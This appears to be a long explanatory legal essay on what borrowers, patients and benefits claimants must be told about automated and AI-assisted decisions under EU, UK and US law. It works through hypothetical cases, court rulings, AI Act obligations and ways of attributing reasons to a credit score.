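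Nobody has decided anything at this stage, so the lender can only describe its system in general terms. It could write that software scores each application on income, debts and payment history and rejects any that score below a cut-off. That would be a decent notice, but it would probably appear in a privacy policy that Tom doesn't read.

If Tom asks after the refusal, Article 15(1)(h) entitles him to information about the logic behind it, along with the data the lender holds about him, normally within a month. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes this right of access as the way most people discover that a computer made a decision about them. But the GDPR doesn't require the refusal itself to mention automation, so Tom has to suspect it before he thinks to ask.

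The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026, fixes this for consumer loans. A lender that refuses an applicant must say if it used automated processing to assess their creditworthiness and tell them about their right to a human assessment. The applicant can also ask for a clear explanation. These rights apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so the lender can't avoid them by having an employee approve the result.

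### When a computer may decide alone

Article 22 of the GDPR limits automated decisions themselves. It applies when a decision about someone is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory statements before its articles, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Tom's case clearly qualifies.

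Although the article is worded as a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, the EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition that applies whether or not someone like Tom objects. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has since agreed. An organisation may let a computer decide only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

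A lender that relies on a contract or consent must at least let Tom give his side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. If a public agency relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, which can be used in fully automated decisions only with the person's explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

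The Dutch data protection authority recently enforced both the prohibition and the duty to inform in a case against the ride-hailing company Uber. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for possible fraud or for customer ratings that were too low, and permanently shut out drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while locked out. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

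The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, but the authority announced the fine only in August 2026. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. Even if the fine stands, none of the money will go to the drivers, who have to claim any compensation separately.

Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." But if Uber had arranged a proper human review, neither Article 22 nor the specific duty to explain the software's logic would have applied, and the drivers would have had a weaker claim to know what the software had contributed.

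### Two kinds of consent

Explicit consent under Article 22 differs from a patient's consent to treatment. Tom would give it by clearly agreeing to let software decide on his application, and he could withdraw it at any time. It would be valid only if he had been free to refuse, which is doubtful if the lender offers no other way to apply.

By signing the biopsy form, Maria gives informed consent to a needle in her chest, but she doesn't consent under the GDPR to the use of her data, including by AI. The hospital usually doesn't need that consent, because the GDPR separately allows health professionals bound by secrecy to use health data for diagnosis and care.

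This would change if the hospital let the software report on scans without a radiologist. The report could then be a solely automated decision based on health data, and the hospital would need either Maria's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. As long as a radiologist signs the report, she doesn't get to choose whether to give that consent.

### When a score counts as the decision

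Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In the case that led to the Court's *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21), a German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the bureau told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but wouldn't reveal the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that it didn't make decisions, since it only supplied scores to lenders.

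The Court rejected this argument on December 7, 2023. It held that a bureau makes an automated decision by producing a score if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The judges worried that borrowers would otherwise be unable to get an explanation from either company. The bureau could say that the lender had decided, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. Under the ruling, a borrower can ask the bureau for the explanation.

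The Court left open how heavily a lender must rely on a score to be covered. A bank whose staff refuse nearly everyone below a cut-off is surely covered. Coverage is less clear if a loan officer weighs the score against a long interview and sometimes overrules it.

Tom doesn't need the ruling, because his lender calculated the score itself and no employee looked at his application. Denise might need it, because an official signed the letter that cut her care. If officials almost always give people the hours that go with their band, the algorithm arguably made the decision when it chose the band. A court might hesitate to apply *SCHUFA* inside one agency, because the case concerned two separate companies, but Denise would be just as badly off without an explanation.

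Denise could also argue that the official's review was only a formality. According to Rijo, the data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, and a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score. To make this argument, she would need evidence of how officials work in practice, such as how often they depart from the band.

### The argument over a right to explanation

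Scholars long disagreed about whether the GDPR entitled someone like Tom to know why a system had refused him. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that the GDPR entitled him only to know how the system worked in general. The right to an explanation of a particular decision appears in Recital 71, and recitals aren't binding. The European Parliament had wanted to put it in the article itself, but the final version left it out.

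Wachter and colleagues also made an argument based on timing. Notices under Articles 13 and 14 come before the decision, so they can't explain it. Article 15 uses the same wording about "the logic involved", and Wachter and colleagues thought it should have the same meaning there, even when somebody asks after the decision.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it. They argued that people need enough of it to exercise their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted the distinction between explaining a system and explaining one result. If a model always gives the same answer to the same data, anyone who fully understands the model and has Tom's data can work out why it refused him.

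Selbst and Powles were more convincing about the purpose of the information than about the distinction. Tom can't contest a refusal well if he doesn't know what caused it, and a lender can reasonably owe him more after the decision than before it, because there is then more to tell. "Fully understands the model" is also a demanding condition. Tom may have no use for a description that would allow an engineer to reproduce his score.

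### What a proper explanation contains

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the matter in February 2025, in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. Its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile operator turned a customer down because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as insufficient. An Austrian court had already found that the company broke the GDPR by giving her neither meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor a good enough reason for withholding it. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked what the company must provide.

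The Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The explanation must enable her to understand the decision and challenge it. The binding text of Article 15 is therefore enough to give people a right to an explanation of their own result.

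Sending the customer an algorithm doesn't meet the standard, because it isn't concise or intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it could help to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed explanations of this kind as something companies could offer without revealing how their models work internally.

Suppose Tom's lender requires 600 points, Tom scored 585, and each open loan lowers an applicant's score by 20 points. The lender could tell him that with one fewer open loan, he would have scored 605 and been accepted. If he had repaid one of his loans two years ago, he would immediately see that something was wrong. If he had only the scoring formula, he would have to work out which of perhaps dozens of variables had mattered and what values the lender had used.

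But the lender could tell him, just as truthfully, that he would have been accepted if he earned €200 a month more. Tom would then conclude that his income was too low and might never discover the old loan. Any of several changes would usually have reversed a refusal, and the lender chooses which to mention. So this kind of explanation works best alongside a list of the data the lender used, and the Court requires a description of those data in any case.

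Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company can't decide for itself whether to withhold the explanation on those grounds. It has to give the data protection authority or a court the information it wants to protect, and that body weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A country's law also can't generally exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

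This is a sensible compromise, though it means a lot of work for someone who only wanted a phone contract. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment on May 28, 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. Few people will go to court over €10 a month, so most will probably get better explanations only if companies improve them before anyone sues.

### The radiologist's signature

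The judgment helps Tom but does very little for Maria. Wachter and colleagues had also pointed out that the words "solely automated" exclude many decisions, and they are still right about that. Maria's radiologist looked at the scan, could have disagreed with the software, and signed the report, so Article 22 almost certainly doesn't apply. The hospital therefore has no clear duty under Articles 13 to 15 to tell her about the software's logic, or even that it used AI.

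The GDPR still gives her some general rights. The hospital must tell her why it uses her data and what kinds of organisations receive the data, which could include a software company. She can also ask for a copy of her records. If the hospital saved the mark that the software put on her scan, the mark is presumably her personal data, and she might learn about the AI from the copy. But she wouldn't know whether the mark had changed the radiologist's mind.

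Maria could try to argue that the human review was only a formality. The experiments described earlier give her some support, since even experienced radiologists can largely repeat a wrong suggestion. But a radiologist influenced by a suggestion has still examined the image. Maria would have a stronger argument with evidence that radiologists at her hospital almost never depart from the software. Even then, *SCHUFA* might not help her, because the lender in that case relied on a score that someone else had calculated, while a radiologist can look at the scan itself.

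One argument for limiting these rights to solely automated decisions is that when a human decides, people can ask that human for reasons, as Maria can ask her doctor. Another is that a duty to explain the logic of every tool behind every decision would cover an enormous number of spreadsheets and calculators.

In practice, however, the affected person often cannot talk to the person who signs. Maria may never meet the radiologist, and Denise has only a name at the bottom of a letter. The rule also gives organisations an incentive to add an employee who checks results competently but rarely changes them. Doing so lets them escape most of their duty to explain the software, even though it still determines the outcome of most cases.

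### How the AI Act reaches assisted decisions

The AI Act covers some of these cases, whether or not a human signed the decision. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes, or *assists* in making, decisions about them. Article 86 gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

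Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation only if the organisation based its decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide that right. Tom would therefore mostly use the GDPR and the credit directive, while Article 86 is more important for Denise. Her agency would have to explain that an algorithm assigned her to a band, how the official used the band, and the main reasons they cut her hours. Article 86 doesn't give her a way to contest the decision, so she would have to use the explanation in an ordinary appeal.

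The two duties cover the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except that the right to explanation does not apply to critical infrastructure. Besides credit, benefits and insurance, the list includes education, employment, policing, migration and the courts. The table shows how the Act treats some uses that affect borrowers, claimants and patients.

| Use of AI | Place in the Act | Notice and explanation |
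|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Annex III, point 5(b) | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | Excepted from point 5(b) | No |
| Deciding who gets essential public benefits and services, or reducing them | Annex III, point 5(a) | Yes |
| Assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance | Annex III, point 5(c) | Yes |
| Sorting emergency calls and emergency patients | Annex III, point 5(d) | Yes |
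| Marking suspicious spots on a scan | Annex I, as a medical device | No |

Maria's software is in the last row because Articles 26(11) and 86 cover only high-risk systems whose use is listed in Annex III. An AI system also counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the laws in Annex I. Those laws include the EU's medical device rules, and diagnostic software normally needs such an assessment, so it counts as high-risk on that basis.

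As a result, a person is entitled to notice when AI has sorted their emergency call, but a woman isn't when AI has helped to find a possible cancer. This is probably because the Act treats medical devices mainly as a matter of product safety, so information about the system goes to the hospital that uses it rather than to the patient. Hospitals still can't ignore the notice duty, because Annex III covers some medical AI, including systems that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for health care. National law can also go further. Italy's, for example, includes a right to know about AI in health care.

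Denise's agency might be able to avoid these obligations in two ways. An Annex III system doesn't count as high-risk if it doesn't materially influence the outcome, for example because it only does preparatory work. This exemption probably wouldn't help the agency, because it never covers a system that profiles people, and an algorithm that assesses a disabled woman's needs from her answers seems to do that.

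The agency might have more success arguing that its algorithm isn't AI. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If the algorithm adds up points from a table that officials drew up, Denise may have no rights under the Act, even though its effect on her is the same. The GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind, whether or not it involves AI.

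### When these duties begin

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply in August 2026. On June 29, 2026, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted an amendment delaying the high-risk rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The amendment took effect in July. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 for products covered by Annex I, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

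So Denise can't yet rely on Article 26(11). She could try Article 86 sooner, because the amendment postpones the chapter on high-risk systems, which doesn't include Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so it's safer to assume she can't use it until December 2027.

Many people will wait even longer, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender could in theory keep an old scoring model for years without owing anyone a notice under the Act, although the GDPR and the credit directive would still apply.

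Article 50 of the Act sets a separate duty, which has applied since August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If a chatbot discussed Maria's results with her, its supplier would have to make sure she could tell it was a chatbot. The software that marked her scan never interacts with her, so Article 50 doesn't help her find out about it.

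### What may happen to Article 22

The amendment to the AI Act was part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Another part of the package, which is not yet law, would change the GDPR, including Article 22.

The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of cases in which organisations may make them. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critical paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban. That slightly overstates the change, because the proposal still allowed such decisions only in the listed cases, and the list was much the same as before. But courts might well interpret exceptions to a right more narrowly than a list of permissions.

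The other change would have more practical effect. Today a lender can rely on the contract exception only if an automated decision is "necessary" for the contract, and one can argue that it isn't necessary if an employee could have assessed the application. The Commission wanted to rule out this argument. A lender could then automate all its refusals even if it had enough staff to do the work, although Tom would keep his right to ask for a human afterwards.

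The member states objected to the first change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed their initial draft in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it seemed to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. EDRi also wrote in *The Digital Omnibus* that the proposal to weaken Article 22 was "no longer present".

This was too optimistic, because the change to the contract exception came back. The Council of the European Union's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), states that the new compromise preserves the prohibition and its limited exceptions, but that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be made without automation. The Council's June draft negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), takes the same position in its recital on Article 22. Under the recital, organisations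 should also choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. This isn't much of a limit, because the options don't include human assessment.

The June draft also deals with abuse of the right of access, which Tom and Denise need to get an explanation. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender could have tried this argument on anyone who wanted an explanation to challenge a loan refusal. Under the Council's wording, the organisation has to demonstrate an abusive intention. One of the examples is a request meant to harm court proceedings or burden public authorities, which an agency under pressure might read broadly. Denise should be safe if she asks for her data to prepare an honest appeal, which is close to what the Court of Justice thinks the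 right is for.

The governments agreed on their final mandate on October 21, 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the last rounds of talks strengthened protection for trade secrets and added a promised report on the burden for small companies, and that the text drops the Commission's separate GDPR articles on cookie consent. None of these changes concerns Article 22, so the Council probably still wants to keep the prohibition and widen the contract exception. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, but the German objections it describes were about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

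Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has a position too, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Two of its committees published a joint draft in June. According to MLex's summary, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier version by the civil liberties committee. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the file, so the draft is only a rough guide to Parliament's final position. Until the two sides agree, the present Article 22 remains in force.

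### The British alternative

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. Rijo explains that organisations may now make significant decisions by computer alone if they provide safeguards, except when the decisions involve sensitive data.

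A British lender therefore no longer has to show that automating Tom's refusal was necessary for a contract, or get his explicit consent. But it must give him information about the decision, let him respond and contest it, and involve a person if he asks. Although the general prohibition, which Tom probably never knew about, no longer protects him, he has a more direct claim to be told about automated decisions about him after they are made.

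Denise's case involves health data, so stricter conditions still apply to solely automated decisions about her care. But the new British rules, like the old ones, depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved. The government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful, which could eventually clarify whether an official who reads a band on a screen and signs a letter is meaningfully involved.

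## What must a refused borrower be told in the United States?

If Tom applied for his car loan in the United States and was refused, the lender would have to tell him its main reasons, but federal law generally wouldn't require it to mention AI. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which sets out the details. Having to state reasons makes it harder for a lender to hide a discriminatory one, and an applicant who reads them may spot a mistake.

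### What the notice must contain

When a US lender refuses credit or makes its terms worse, it must send an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the rule, Regulation B, and publishes its text. *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives the lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must include the lender's name and address, a standard paragraph about discrimination, and the name of the federal agency that oversees the lender. It must also give specific reasons, or say that the applicant can get them within 30 days by asking within 60 days.

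None of these items concerns technology. Tom would get the same kind of notice whether the lender used a neural network or had a loan officer read his file. Regulation B even makes him a little less likely to hear about the software, because "you didn't reach our qualifying score" isn't an acceptable reason, though it would at least have told him that the lender used a scoring system.

The reasons a lender gives must be its actual reasons for the refusal. The CFPB's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to name the factors they scored, even if an applicant can't see what a factor such as "age of automobile" has to do with repaying a loan. If an applicant fails the automated score, the reasons must come from the score, but if he passes and a loan officer then turns him down, they must come from what the officer reviewed. The lender therefore has to keep track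 of which one led to the refusal, although it doesn't have to tell the applicant.

A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the borrower. For example, the CFPB allows the lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

### How a lender finds its reasons

A traditional credit score gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose Tom's 585 points, 15 short of the lender's pass mark, came from six factors. To find the reasons for refusing him, the lender compares his points on each factor with a reference score and reports the factors where he fell furthest short. The reference can be the average for that factor among applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark, or the average among all applicants. The CFPB also accepts other references that give similar results.

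| Factor | Tom's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of open loans | 60 | 90 | 30 | 96 | 36 |
| Income | 95 | 105 | 10 | 125 | 30 |
| Down payment | 80 | 88 | 8 | 96 | 16 |
| Time in current job | 70 | 82 | 12 | 74 | 4 |
| Payment history | 150 | 140 | −10 | 165 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 130 | 100 | −30 | 94 | −36 |
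| Total | 585 | 605 | 20 | 650 | 65 |

The CFPB doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but it thinks more than four are unlikely to help, so suppose the lender gives four. If the lender compares Tom with people who barely got a loan, the reasons are his open loans, time in his job, income and down payment. If it compares him with all applicants, they are his open loans, income, down payment and payment history, even though his payment history is better than the average for people who barely got a loan.

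Both lists are accurate, and the lender may use either method. Comparing Tom with people who barely passed is probably more useful to him, since he wants to know what kept him from getting the loan. Lenders usually turn the factors into stock phrases, known as reason codes, so he would read something like "number of open loans" and wouldn't see any of the points.

### What Tom can do with the reasons

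Tom has three open loans, but the lender counted four because his file still contains the one he repaid two years ago. The error lowered his score by 20 points, and he would have passed without it. Open loans come first on both lists. But if the notice contains only the words "number of open loans", Tom has no way of knowing that the lender counted four, and he may well conclude that three is too many.

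The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a lender that relied on a credit bureau's report to tell Tom so and identify the bureau. He can then get a free copy of the report, find the old loan and dispute it. If the lender used a credit score, it may also have to give him the score and up to four key factors behind it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about his credit. The CFPB doesn't accept those factors as a substitute for the lender's own reasons, so Tom could get two overlapping lists in one letter, one explaining his score and one explaining his refusal.

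A refused borrower's rights under the FCRA depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that looks at an applicant's rental history. If a reporting agency supplied the history, the FCRA applies. If the applicant uploaded their own rent receipts, they get only the reasons that ECOA requires. Under the FCRA, employers, landlords and insurers must also give notice if they act against someone because of a consumer report, according to a CFPB circular in the Federal Register (2024).

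There is little direct evidence on whether refused borrowers understand the reasons they are given or act on them. The CFPB's view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help is plausible, but its commentary cites no study. The bigger problem is probably that each reason contains so little information. The EU's highest court requires an explanation that lets people tell which of their data a company used and how. An American lender can comply with ECOA without giving Tom the one number that would show him the mistake, though writing "number of open loans (our records show four)" would cost very little. A lender could test whether the added detail helps by sending each version to some refused applicants and comparing how many report an error.

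### When the score isn't a simple sum

In a points-based system, an extra open loan lowers Tom's score by the same 20 points whatever else is in his file. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the inputs have no fixed point values to compare.

Suppose the lender switches to a model with only three inputs. A reference applicant scores 650 and Tom scores 585, so the lender has to explain a difference of 65 points. Tom's short time in his job lowers his score by 21 points. On their own, his open loans lower it by 10 and his small down payment by 4, but the model subtracts another 30 when an applicant has both many loans and a small down payment. It isn't obvious which of the two the lender should attribute those 30 points to.

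Shapley values are a common way to divide them. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to share out the winnings of a game among players who had earned them together. Applied to Tom, it works like this:

1. Start with the reference applicant and change the three inputs to Tom's values, one after another.
2. Write down how much the score falls at each change.
3. Repeat this for every possible order, and average the falls for each input.

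If the loans change before the down payment, the applicant loses 10 points. If they change afterwards, the loss is 40, because it then includes the extra 30. Each happens in half of the six possible orders, so the average is 25. The same calculation gives 19 for the down payment, and the loss from the job is 21 in every order. The three values add up to exactly 65, which is one of the method's attractions. For a points-based score, the order makes no difference, so Shapley values measured against the average applicant are the same as the shortfalls in the first table.

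Other methods are just as easy to defend. The lender could give the reference applicant one of Tom's values at a time and leave the other two unchanged. Or it could improve one of Tom's inputs at a time and see how many points he would gain.

| Method | Open loans | Down payment | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the reference applicant one of Tom's values | 10 | 4 | 21 |
| Shapley values | 25 | 19 | 21 |
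| Give Tom one of the reference applicant's values | 40 | 34 | 21 |

A lender that reports only the main reason would cite Tom's job under the first method and his loans under the other two, even though the model and his data are the same each time. The lender could pick the method that gives the least embarrassing reasons without Tom ever finding out.

The choice of reference applicant matters as much as it did for the simpler score. Suppose the lender picks someone who made the same small down payment as Tom but otherwise matches the first reference applicant. That person scores 646. The down payment, which accounted for 19 points in the first comparison, is no longer a reason because the two applicants don't differ on it, and the loans account for all 40 points.

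Real models have far more than three inputs. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software estimates the values by sampling orders or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. The lender also has to decide how to group related inputs, because twenty measures of payment behaviour may each matter very little but together matter more than anything else.

Correlated inputs cause another difficulty. Some versions of the method avoid unrealistic combinations by filling in values that usually accompany the ones already set. They can then attribute part of a refusal to an input the model ignores, just because it is correlated with one the model uses. A lender that reported such an input would probably break Regulation B, since the commentary limits the reasons to factors the system scored.

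The CFPB's commentary doesn't mention Shapley values. It lets lenders use any method whose results are substantially similar to those from comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average, but it isn't clear how that standard applies to a model without separate factor scores.

### The circulars on complex algorithms

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. The first, Circular 2022-03, confirmed that lenders must give reasons for all credit decisions, whatever technology they use, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explained in *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022). Lenders weren't excused if their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", in words quoted by another law firm, Krieg DeVault. So a lender couldn't lawfully use a model to refuse Tom if it couldn't work out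 why the model had rejected him.

Regulation B comes with sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons for refusal. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), the CFPB said that lenders using AI may not rely on that checklist if the reasons on it don't accurately reflect why they refused. If a model marked Tom down because of where he shops, the lender couldn't just choose the closest reason on the list. The CFPB also thought that a phrase such as "purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough.

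The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, mostly because its new policy was to avoid issuing guidance, and the nonprofit National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the CFPB didn't question their content. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but also as deciding that it should no longer enforce or rely on the guidance.

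ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary still bind lenders in late 2026, and none of them makes an exception for AI. A lender must still give specific, accurate reasons for a refusal and may not leave out a principal one, so it needs to know why its model refused somebody. Lenders have lost some guidance on how detailed a reason must be when it comes from unusual data, and have less cause to fear that the CFPB will insist on the detail. Borrowers' lawyers can still try to use the CFPB's old reasoning in court, and NCLC (2025) explains how.

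### Colorado will require lenders to mention the system

From January 1, 2027, a lender in Colorado will have to tell Tom about the automated system. The Colorado General Assembly replaced the state's 2024 AI act, which had never taken effect, with a narrower law that applies when a system's output materially influences an important decision, as Tom's score clearly does. The law covers lenders but largely exempts hospitals, although hospitals must give patients a general notice about advanced technologies, and more detailed information when they use a system to decide whether a patient gets financial assistance.

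A lender that sends Tom a federal adverse action notice doesn't need to send a second letter if the first also contains what Colorado requires. The legislature suggests a brief statement that an automated system materially influenced the decision, with instructions for finding out more.

It's less clear how much Tom would learn about what the system did. The state's August draft of the detailed rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), included an example of a refused personal loan. In that example, the lender's federal notice was enough if it also explained the applicant's rights and how to get the system's name, version and developer, as well as the types and sources of data it used. The draft didn't require the notice to describe the system's role in plain language, although the statute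 seems to. Under the draft, Tom would have known that a system was involved but not necessarily that it had decided alone.

Another example in the draft involved a bank that sent an overdue credit card debt to collections without a federal notice. The bank had to tell the customer that it had based the decision solely on an automated system, and that the system had made inferences from the customer's location, credit score and payment history. If a score was a principal reason, the draft required organisations to disclose the score itself. Someone in arrears could therefore have learned more about the AI than someone refused a loan. The Colorado Department of Law also brought back the main idea of the 2022 circular, since an organisation that couldn't accurately explain its system's principal reasons would not comply.

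The department revised the draft in October and has since adopted final rules. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

Tom may benefit most from the right to see and correct his data. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) lists this right among the main changes for banks. If Tom asks for his data, he can see that the lender counted four loans.

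He can't sue under the new law if the lender ignores him, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Enforcement will probably be lenient at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the state had kept the January start date and offered companies only a promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wanted companies to have at least another year.

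A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted this possibility in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) when the governor signed the law in May, but in November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected it to start on January 1.

### California's rules mostly miss borrowers

California's regulations on automated decisions start on the same day but will probably do very little for Tom. They are part of the state's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, and on paper they cover lending. A business must give notice before it uses an automated system for a significant decision, and it must explain the system's logic and the result if the person asks. In some cases the person can opt out. The rules apply only when the system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making,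 so they don't cover a system that merely informs an employee who makes the decision. Tom's refusal would meet this test because no employee looked at his application.

But the regulations apply only where the privacy law does. Zweifel-Keegan expects this to exclude many automated systems, partly because the law covers only certain businesses. More important for borrowers, the law exempts personal data governed by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, and that data includes most of what a lender collects from personal loan applicants. It also exempts much of the use of credit reports. Colorado's act covers data that California exempts, so Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects Colorado's rules to influence AI policy more widely.

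A refused borrower in California will therefore usually get the federal notice but no information about AI. If the same lender used an algorithm to reject Tom for a job, it would probably have to tell him about the algorithm.

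## What must a benefits claimant be told?

A US agency that cuts Denise's home care must tell her why, in enough detail for her to challenge the cut. The Constitution gives her this right whether the agency relied on an algorithm, a table of points or a nurse. French law goes further and requires agencies to say when they used an algorithm. But several governments have used computers to cut benefits or demand repayment while telling people almost nothing, and it took lawyers and journalists years to find out what had gone wrong.

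### Why the state owes more than a lender

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids US states to take people's property without due process of law, which roughly means fair procedures. A benefit that someone already receives under fixed rules counts as property. The amendment didn't protect Tom, because it doesn't bind private lenders and he never had a right to the loan he asked for. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York residents challenged the way officials stopped their welfare payments. The Supreme Court held that officials must first give a recipient timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to answer in person and confront witnesses. These steps had to come first because someone with no other income might have nothing to live on while waiting for a later hearing.

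The Court was less generous in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that he should have had a hearing beforehand. To decide what procedure he was due, the Court weighed three factors:

1. The person's interest in what the government wants to take away.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much another safeguard would probably reduce that risk.
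3. The government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

Eldridge lost, partly because his benefits didn't depend on financial need and partly because officials relied mainly on doctors' reports, which the Court considered trustworthy.

In Europe, the duty to give reasons comes mostly from national administrative law. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes it on the EU's own institutions, but Denise would be dealing with a national or local agency. German social law requires written reasons. An agency can leave them out of a decision it makes with automatic equipment if the circumstances don't call for them, but a cut of 12 hours surely does. When reasons are left out, the recipient has a year to ask for them.

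France has the most specific rule. An agency that bases a decision about a person on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person asks, the agency must explain how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used, and how it weighted those data in that person's case. The rule also covers simple formulas, so an agency couldn't avoid it by arguing that its software isn't AI, an argument that might work under the EU's AI Act.

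### Weighing Denise's 12 hours

Denise's interest is very strong. The agency can restore her hours after an appeal, but it can't undo the mornings she spent in bed because nobody came. Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, usually pays for this kind of home care, so she probably can't afford the missing hours herself. That makes her case more like *Goldberg* than *Mathews*.

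The risk of a mistake is also considerable. Her assessor wrongly recorded that she can get out of bed unaided, and the official who signed the letter saw only the resulting band. If the agency listed the answers that had changed since last year and explained how they affected her band, she could quickly spot the error. This safeguard would help much less if the answers were right but the algorithm was badly designed.

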